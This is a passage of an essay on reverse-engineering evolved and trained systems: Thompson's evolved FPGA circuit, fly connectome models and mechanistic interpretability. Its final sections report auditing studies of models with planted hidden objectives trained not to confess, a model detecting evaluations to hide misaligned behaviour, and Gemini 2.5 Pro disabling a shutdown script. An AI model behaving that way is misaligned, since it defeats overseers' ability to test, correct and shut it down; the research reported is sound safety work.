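apart from small calibration factors. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen with a bias towards high scores, often by splicing two strings together, and each had an average of 2.7 random changes. The run took two to three weeks and covered 5,000 generations.

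Nobody designed the circuit, but the score that Thompson had chosen in advance served as its specification. The score left undefined which tone should produce the higher voltage. The best circuits around generation 1,400 gave a mostly high output for 1 kHz, but by generation 2,800 the high output was for 10 kHz.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time.

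### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a route. He then used a program to fix cells at a constant 0 or 1, leaving each one fixed if the circuit performed no worse, and made the final checks by eye. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

Some of those 32 cells were not on any of the routes he had traced. Holding one of them at a constant value badly damaged the circuit's performance, although the cell's output was not routed anywhere. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in the configuration.

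The circuit also depended on temperature and on the particular piece of silicon it used. It worked over the range of about 10 °C that the laboratory had passed through during the run. Brief errors appeared when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the windows on a breezy evening. Loading the same string into another corner of the chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in that corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

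Engineers avoid these problems by giving every gate time to settle at 0 or 1 before anything uses its output. This is why a simulation of Maggie's netlist could match the real chip. Thompson deliberately did not require this settling time, so his circuit could use any physical effect that improved its score.

### What the 1999 analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis of the circuit in 1999. They began by drawing it as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. The drawing had three parts, each with loops that could carry a signal back to its starting point.

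This drawing made the behaviour harder to understand. When the input goes high, the gates in two of the parts settle within 20 nanoseconds and don't switch again until the input goes low. The third part holds the current output. Each high pulse lasts 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 for the 1 kHz tone, so the gates are still for almost all of it. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output takes the value that matches the pulse's length. The circuit must therefore time the pulse through some physical change that happens while no gate is switching.

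Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity and found none. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse, and a detector for extremely short signals registered nothing. Neither a software simulation of the gates nor a copy they built from separate chips, with similar delays between its parts, ever reproduced the behaviour.

They also traced the circuit's ancestors back to the first one that responded to the length of a pulse, and so could begin to do the task. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The two configurations differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored.

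The analysis did explain much of the rest. When a pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation depend on how long the pulse was. Thompson and Layzell could simulate how the other two parts turn this difference into a steady output. The process relies on precise delays, and the cells with no path to the output affect it because they sit beside the wires that carry the delayed signals, or are part of that route. Thompson and Layzell could not determine how the pulse's length changes the start of the oscillation, but they guessed that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon.

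No test during the run had lasted long, so the circuit might work for months and then fail. Even with only a partial explanation of the circuit, Thompson and Layzell could judge this very unlikely, because every high half-cycle returns all the gates to a known state.

Thompson's circuit suggests that wiring alone may not be enough to explain a brain, although brains probably depend less on the quirks of one specimen. The circuit only had to work in one corner of one chip. A fly's genes have to build a working brain in many different bodies and at many temperatures, which should eliminate mechanisms that work only in a single specimen. To make circuits similarly robust, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips held at different temperatures.

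### From electron micrographs to a connectome

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and line up the pictures. They then trace every neuron's branches from slice to slice and mark the synapses.

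For the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, people traced the wiring with felt-tip pens on printed images. This took a decade, according to the review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026). The map of the adult female fruit fly's brain was made from 21 million images taken by Davi Bock's laboratory, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

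| Map | Published | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | About 300 neurons |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | About 140,000 neurons |
| Part of a mouse's visual cortex | 2025 | About one cubic millimetre |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | More than 166,000 neurons |

The fly figures come from Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it contains circuits that move the legs and wings.

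The mouse map covers only a fragment of a brain, and a whole mouse brain has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly's. But researchers also recorded how neurons in that fragment responded to images. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* combines the map with these recordings and reports that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, across several layers and visual areas.

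### What the images leave out

Building a working model from a connectome takes much more additional information than building one from the 6502's netlist did. Kyllmann and Keesey describe several things the images do not show directly.

- How strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers can count the synapses between them, but the count is only a rough guide.
- Whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Software can predict from a synapse's appearance which chemical it releases, with some errors, but the same chemical can have either effect. In flies, glutamate excites or inhibits depending on the receptor that receives it.
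- Electrical junctions, through which current passes directly between neurons. Most maps largely miss them.
- Neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave, for instance when an animal is hungry.
- How each neuron responds to its inputs, and how its synapses change as the animal learns.

Even the first of these can change what a circuit does. Suppose two neurons, A and B, inhibit each other and both receive a constant input of 1. Each neuron's activity settles at that input minus w times the activity of the other, and cannot fall below zero:

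a = max(0, 1 − wb), b = max(0, 1 − wa).

| Strength w | Activity of A and B | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | Returns to the same balance, whichever neuron was ahead |
| 2 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | Stays with whichever neuron was ahead |

(With w = 2, both neurons could also rest at 0.33, but the slightest disturbance would tip them into one of the other states.)

The pair can store one bit when inhibition is strong but nothing when it is weak, even though the wiring diagram and the signs of the connections are the same in both cases.

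### Adding a task to the fly's visual wiring

Researchers can fill in the missing numbers by assuming that the circuit does something useful and looking for values that let it do so. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the pathways that flies use to detect motion. The model combines several partial maps and has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections.

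Lappalainen and colleagues used the maps to set which neurons connected and how many synapses they shared. They used earlier studies of neurotransmitters and receptors to set whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. To reduce the unknowns, they assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike. This left 734 adjustable numbers: a response time and a resting voltage for each type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types.

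They then trained the model on video clips, using no recordings of real neurons. They adjusted the 734 numbers until a second, smaller network could calculate from the model's activity how each part of the picture was moving. Detecting motion requires comparing moments, and the smaller network received the activity from only one moment at a time, so the model of the fly's neurons had to make the comparison. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and concentrated on the ten that performed best.

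They compared the results with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect moving bright and dark edges.

Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also predicted well which cells prefer brightening or darkening, so those preferences follow mostly from the wiring and the signs. The random models were poor at predicting which cells respond to a particular direction of motion. The researchers needed both the detailed wiring and the task to predict that.

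The wiring and the task, even together, did not determine a single answer. The 50 models gave different results for a cell type called T4c, which in real flies responds to upward motion.

| Direction that T4c prefers in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Up | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The models that correctly predicted T4c's preference for upward motion had the lowest error, but only by about 0.4% over those that predicted downward motion. That difference is weak evidence for choosing between two mechanisms. A recording from T4c would show which is right, and would also indicate whether the models had the correct light and dark preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that feed it. Those preferences were correct in the models where T4c preferred upward motion and swapped in the models where it preferred downward motion.

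The study is good evidence that researchers can predict what individual cells do from the wiring if they already know the circuit's function. Decades of experiments had established that these pathways detect motion. An investigator with only the wiring map would not have known what to train the model to do.

### A whole-brain model with one adjustable number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons of the female fly's brain as identical simple units, without assuming a task or training the model. An incoming signal raises or lowers a unit's voltage, which then drifts back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires. The effect of one neuron on another depends on the number of synapses between them, whether the first neuron is predicted to excite or inhibit the second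 based on the chemical it releases, and a single adjustable number that sets the strength of every synapse.

The main test was feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, it fired in only one of 100. The result therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring.

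They then compared the model with living flies for 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. Each group of flies had genetic changes that let light activate one of these types. They predicted that the proboscis would lift if activating the same type in the model made MN9 fire.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

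The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure overstates its predictive ability, because most types do nothing to the proboscis and always predicting "no lifting" would have scored 87%. More informatively, ten of the model's 11 positive predictions were right, and it identified ten of the 14 types that had an effect. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the 106 types in the table, 84% agreed.

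In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibited MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. This was unexpected because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to mildly salty food. Experiments confirmed the prediction. Flies with active Ir94e neurons extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still responded to a strong solution.

Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings agreed, although the synapse counts alone might suggest that both would. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that act on the same target. This could explain its weaker effect, but nobody had yet tested that in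 a fly.

Some of the model's failures show where wiring alone was not enough to predict the fly's behaviour. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by lifting that neuron's inhibition of others. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Blocking a gene that neurons need to make certain signalling chemicals had the same effect as silencing Usnea, which suggests that Usnea acts through chemicals that the connectome does not record.

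### How much a few recordings can add

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, two neuroscientists who study small nervous systems, argued in 2013 that a wiring diagram is necessary but does not determine what a circuit does. One of their main examples was a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have known its connections for decades. Neuromodulators can change the circuit's rhythm, and even move a neuron from one rhythm to another, without changing those connections. The diagram therefore does not show which of the circuit's several functions is active.

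The roundworm supports their case. Its wiring map is 40 years old and tiny by current standards, but Shiu and colleagues cite recent work showing that the map alone poorly predicts how activity spreads between the worm's neurons, apparently in part because some signals travel outside the synapses. Shiu and colleagues themselves write that wiring "constrains, but does not dictate" how a circuit works.

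The more hopeful view is that a wiring diagram plus a few recordings will be enough to understand many circuits. The pair of neurons above shows why that could work. Someone who knows the diagram and finds A resting at 0.67 can calculate that w is 0.5 and that B is also at 0.67. If A is at 1, B must be at 0. Without the diagram, they could infer nothing about B from a recording of A.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same idea in much larger networks. They simulated a "teacher" network that stood in for a brain, and gave a "student" network the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how sharply each one responds. The same wiring can produce different activity depending on these properties. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar then adjusted the student until it matched recordings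 from some of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also matched the rest.

Given the wiring, recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the others far better than chance, but the prediction failed without it. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns make up the network's activity, not on the network's size. For example, if 10,000 neurons mostly follow five shared patterns, the number needed reflects those five patterns. Two of the teachers used real wiring, from a fly larva's movement circuit and from the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. The theory also indicates which neurons would be most useful to record.

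In these simulations, the student lacked the values of the teacher's properties but had the right kind of equations, an advantage no biologist has. A real circuit may include electrical junctions or neuromodulators that the model leaves out, and a good match to a few neurons could then hide a wrong mechanism. Qian et al. (2024), in *Partial Observation Can Induce Mechanistic Mismatches in Data-Constrained RNNs*, found that a model fitted to recordings from part of a circuit can reproduce the activity of individual neurons and still work differently from the original.

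Wiring has also led to discoveries about cells that no one had recorded from. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly map to predict that six little-studied types of visual neuron respond to the orientation of edges and help the fly recognise shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings later confirmed the predicted function of three of these types, the Dm3 neurons. They describe several similar successes, including the discovery of a group of eight neurons that makes a fly's escape circuit easier to trigger. A review like theirs is a poor guide to how often such predictions fail, because researchers are less likely to publish the failures.

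The two positions are closer than they first appear. Bargmann and Marder did not claim that wiring is useless, and Lappalainen and colleagues state that neither wiring nor task is enough to determine a mechanism. The hopeful view looks right for circuits that work mainly through fast synapses, such as the fly's motion pathways. It is much weaker for a circuit like the crab's, where researchers would have to record under each important neuromodulator because a recording under one would reveal little about the rhythm under another.

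### What an evolved part is for

Thompson wrote down the score he used to select circuits, so anyone can look up what his circuit is for. The fly has no such written score, so it is less clear whether "What is this neuron for?" has an answer.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1990s that biology is a kind of reverse-engineering, even though organisms have no designer. An engineer who finds an odd lever in a rival's machine assumes it is there for a reason and works out what it would be good for. Dennett held that biologists can reason the same way, because natural selection preserves variants that work better than the alternatives. A wing is for flying because wings became common by making flight possible, although no one ever had that purpose in mind.

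Dennett also warned that an investigator can go wrong by expecting each part to have one separate job, and this fits Thompson's circuit well. Human engineers try to keep parts from interfering with one another because they cannot foresee every side effect. Selection has no foresight, so side effects that happen to help tend to survive.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied in 1997 that many features of organisms arose as by-products of other changes, not to serve a function, though some became useful later. His example was reading. The human brain reached its present size long before anyone invented writing, so selection cannot have shaped it for reading.

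It still makes sense to ask what a part is for after Gould's reply, but the answer may be "nothing", and what the part does now is weak evidence of why it exists. Dennett accepted that by-products exist but thought biologists could identify them only through the same engineering analysis, by asking what the alternatives were and what drawbacks each would have had. That method seems right, but it requires facts about the past that a connectome does not contain.

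The motion study has the same limit. Training the model to detect motion improved its predictions, which is good evidence that the fly's circuit computes motion. But Lappalainen and colleagues point out that motion is only one of many things the visual system computes, and they did not test whether a model trained on a different task would predict the recordings equally well. Neither result could show which of these abilities helped the fly's ancestors survive.

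Thompson's final circuit works just as well with 68 of its 100 cells fixed in place. Some of those 68 cells may never have done anything, while others may have helped an ancestor and then become unnecessary. An investigator with the saved ancestors could test this by loading them into the chip, fixing the same cells and measuring the scores, but nobody can run that test on the ancestors of a fly.

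## Trained neural networks: every number known, no design to consult

Researchers can examine a trained neural network far more closely than a fly's brain. They can read the strength of every connection, record every artificial neuron at once and repeat the same input as often as they like. They can also save copies during training, so they have the earlier versions that Thompson had and biologists lack. Even so, the people who build large networks usually can't explain how one arrives at an answer.

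### What people design and what training produces

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often replacing negative totals with zero. Engineers choose the architecture, which sets how many neurons there are and how they connect. They also write the training procedure, which starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

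Some companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and testers can compare a model's answers with them. Nobody writes an equivalent document describing how a model computes those answers. Training keeps whatever weights reduce the error, so researchers have to infer from the finished network what steps those weights carry out.

### Weights as a compiled program

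Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers, compares it to reverse-engineering machine code.

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Machine code | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations (the numbers that neurons pass on) |
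| Variable | A neuron, or a combination of neurons |

The comparison with machine code suggests why reverse-engineering a neural network might be possible. Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, but its weights, like machine code, are a finite description that covers every input. To use that description, Olah argues, an analyst must divide the network's activity into variables and work out what each one stands for, just as someone reading the line "y = x + 5" needs to know what x and y are to make much sense of it.

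Unlike a compiled program, a trained neural network never had source code. Olah, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, points out that a software engineer states a goal, writes source code and then compiles it, while training goes straight from a goal to weights. When a decompiler labels a value iVar1, it is replacing a name that a programmer chose, and anyone who obtains the source code can check a guess about that value. Nobody ever named the neurons, so analysts have no original names to check their guesses against. There was also no compiler, so they cannot use knowledge of how compilers usually translate a loop or a comparison.

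Many neurons in a trained network respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron often can't be read as a single variable. Olah's main hypothesis is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as a curve or a car in a picture, though Olah says he has no fully satisfactory definition. In small test networks where researchers chose the features themselves, two numbers could represent five features as long as few of them occurred together. Olah warned that until researchers can separate such features, a network may always have behaviours that nobody expects.

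### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. For example, 100 + 50 should give 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network is a one-layer transformer, a miniature version of the design behind most language models. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

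Anyone can test all 12,769 pairs, so there is no doubt about what the trained network does. Nanda and colleagues studied how it does this and found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds angles, much as the hour hand of a clock goes from 10 to 1 in three hours.

The network represents the position of a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. It combines the two inputs using the identities

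cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is 1 when c is correct, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, a whole number of turns. A wrong answer scores lower, but sometimes only slightly. With k = 14, eight steps lead almost exactly back to the starting point, so for 100 + 50 the wrong answer 45 scores nearly as well as the correct answer, 37. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores for five values of k. The table shows three candidate answers to 100 + 50, assuming for simplicity that all five values count equally.

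| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Some of the evidence comes from reading the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of k) were prominent in the numbers that represent the inputs, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. The weights leading from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at those five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues read the neurons' activity through these weights and found the sums predicted by the first two identities. These sums accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency.

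The researchers also tested their explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When they replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the formulas, accuracy stayed the same.

These changes tested a prediction, unlike the 6502 lesions. Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. That description is fair for the algorithm, but 79 neurons did not fit a formula well, and the five waves account for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

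The explanation also showed how the mechanism arose. The network first memorised its training examples and got most new pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get nearly all the new pairs right, a change that researchers call grokking. Copies saved during training showed that the network had been building the wave mechanism since about pass 1,400, although its answers to new pairs barely improved for thousands of passes. The sudden improvement came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

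### The same sums by another method

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm (*The Clock and the Pizza*). They called Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also puts numbers on a circle, but it uses the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 8, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre to 4. The inputs 9 and 11 also sum to 8 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies on the same line, on the opposite side of the centre, towards 10. Each answer has its own line, so the network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint falls on.

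This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The Pizza's score shows this weakness as an extra factor that shrinks to zero for opposite numbers:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Several circles with different spacings can compensate for one another's errors. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 33% of pairs and three circles together for 91%, while the full network got every pair right.

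A Clock and a Pizza can therefore give identical answers, but the scores behind them differ. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, so a fairly good fit is not enough reason to accept an explanation.

Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one method to the other by changing their width or the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input counts. Attention makes it easy to multiply values that depend on the inputs, which the Clock requires. Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. By a strict test, only 34% of one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left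 for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract algorithm behind these differing solutions. Even if one description covers them all, a researcher still needs the details that distinguish the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm to predict which inputs a particular network handles poorly.

### Networks with a known answer

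Nobody can look up the right explanation of how most trained networks work. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) starts with a known explanation, in the form of a short, readable program, and compiles it into the weights of a transformer. One such program sorts numbers by counting how many of the others are smaller than each one. For 30, 10 and 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are the positions the numbers should move to, counting from 0. An interpretability method applied to the weights should find this procedure.

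Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained another network to turn Tracr weights back into programs. It recovered more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers did the same job as the original. However, Tracr gives every variable its own place, while ordinary training may pack many features into the same neurons, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on an ordinary network. *InterpBench* (2024) is meant to be a more realistic test, with 85 networks that researchers trained to follow known circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour.

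Known answers have also exposed problems with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for undoing superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations x as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where most of the z's are zero. Researchers hope that each direction d will correspond to one feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had defined, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

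Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, whose features nobody knows. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored nearly as well on standard tests. On how easily the features could be interpreted, they scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found real features, though the result doesn't prove that ordinary autoencoders find none.

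### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a large model and ask other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to look for it. Three teams could study the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed. The result suggests that access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights, the training data or both made the difference.

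*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and had then been trained not to confess it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

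| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers already begun for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Activations altered to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools treat the model strictly as a black box, with no access to its internals, and use another AI model to write varied prompts. Tools that read or alter activations helped with one easier group, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but sparse autoencoders added little for any group.

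These figures measure how well one agent used each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the conclusion, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Continuing plain text exposed more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but most of its advantage disappeared when models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Behaviours that arise by accident could be easier or harder to find than either kind.

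### When several explanations fit

The auditors had one correct answer to find because somebody had planted it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests whether only one explanation of a network's mechanism meets the usual standards of interpretability, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. One network had learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A designer could build XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

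The computer found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. A second search started from two possible algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. When the researchers changed a step in either algorithm and made the matching change in the network, the outputs always agreed. In the 6502 study, tests of this kind separated right explanations from deliberately wrong ones, but here they could not distinguish between two good ones.

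The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers increased each of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network, a position the paper itself takes seriously. Another, from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), is that explanations at different levels of detail ought to differ. That is true, as the five levels of a chip show, but it doesn't address the XOR result, where the competing explanations were all at the same level.

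A third reply is that the differences may be superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different parts carried out the same computation, much as two arrangements of gates can both be adders. This would remove some of the conflict between explanations, but not when they describe different algorithms.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem extends beyond tiny networks to language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested small groups of neurons in three families of language model and found that alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high.

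Any method also needs a rule for translating neuron activity into the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation may be as complicated as the researcher likes. The translation itself can then carry out the algorithm, so a match is no evidence of how the network works.

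Most researchers therefore allow only linear translations, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a variable in a large language model that needs a nonlinear translation, although researchers have found one in small networks. The restriction seems reasonable for now, but researchers who look only for linear variables will miss any that are nonlinear.

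### What the methods establish about large models

Published explanations of language models cover small parts of their behaviour. A 2022 study found the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. The circuit has more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. It leaves the model's other main type of layer unexplained. *Position* (2026) adds that the study never stated whether the circuit included every route by which information reached the answer. The paper also lists similar unstated assumptions for other methods, including the assumption that sparse autoencoders capture all the features that matter.

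Newer methods can handle larger models by explaining one answer at a time. They graph which features affected which others in producing that answer, and a person then sorts the features into meaningful groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do the sorting. They tested this on questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", where the step is Texas. Their method found a group for that step in 97 of 100 cases. This is good evidence that the step is present in the graphs, but the researchers knew what to look for, and each graph describes only one answer.

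Explanations can also change with the researcher's choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that researchers can find a substantially different circuit if they replace their examples with equivalent ones, such as other pictures of the same kind of object. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a case where two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third judged both partly correct but not directly comparable.

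Some results are hard to reproduce. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) checked interpretability research, including work by AI agents, by running its code. Many of the programs failed to run, often because software was missing or the code mishandled the model's internal parts. One AI agent had reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the replication got 0.72. The difference is small, but it appeared in all three checks, which suggests a fault in the original procedure rather than chance.

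### Full understanding or narrower goals

In late 2025 the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, the first author of the modulo-113 study, gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for work that researchers can check against practical tasks connected to safety. The team's essay, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, says near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected classifiers built on them to handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly proved wrong. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

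Recent models often output text saying they may be in a test, which weakens behavioural checks much as Volkswagen's test-detecting software did. The team's main example of useful interpretability addresses this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at detecting them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity linked to this detection. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

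They did this without fully understanding how the model recognises a test. But the 8% may not be the true rate, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and may have changed other things too.

The DeepMind team also recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated clearly that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its weights or activations.

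In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the larger goal of mechanistic understanding. He compares testing a network's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead. He likens mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

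A critic commenting on the essay replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even an answer to one narrow question could be wrong because of some structure elsewhere in the model. The critic also pointed to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one. Sejnowski had said that brains do the same. These are strong objections to the idea that one person could understand a whole model, but they don't rule out fuller explanations of particular behaviours.

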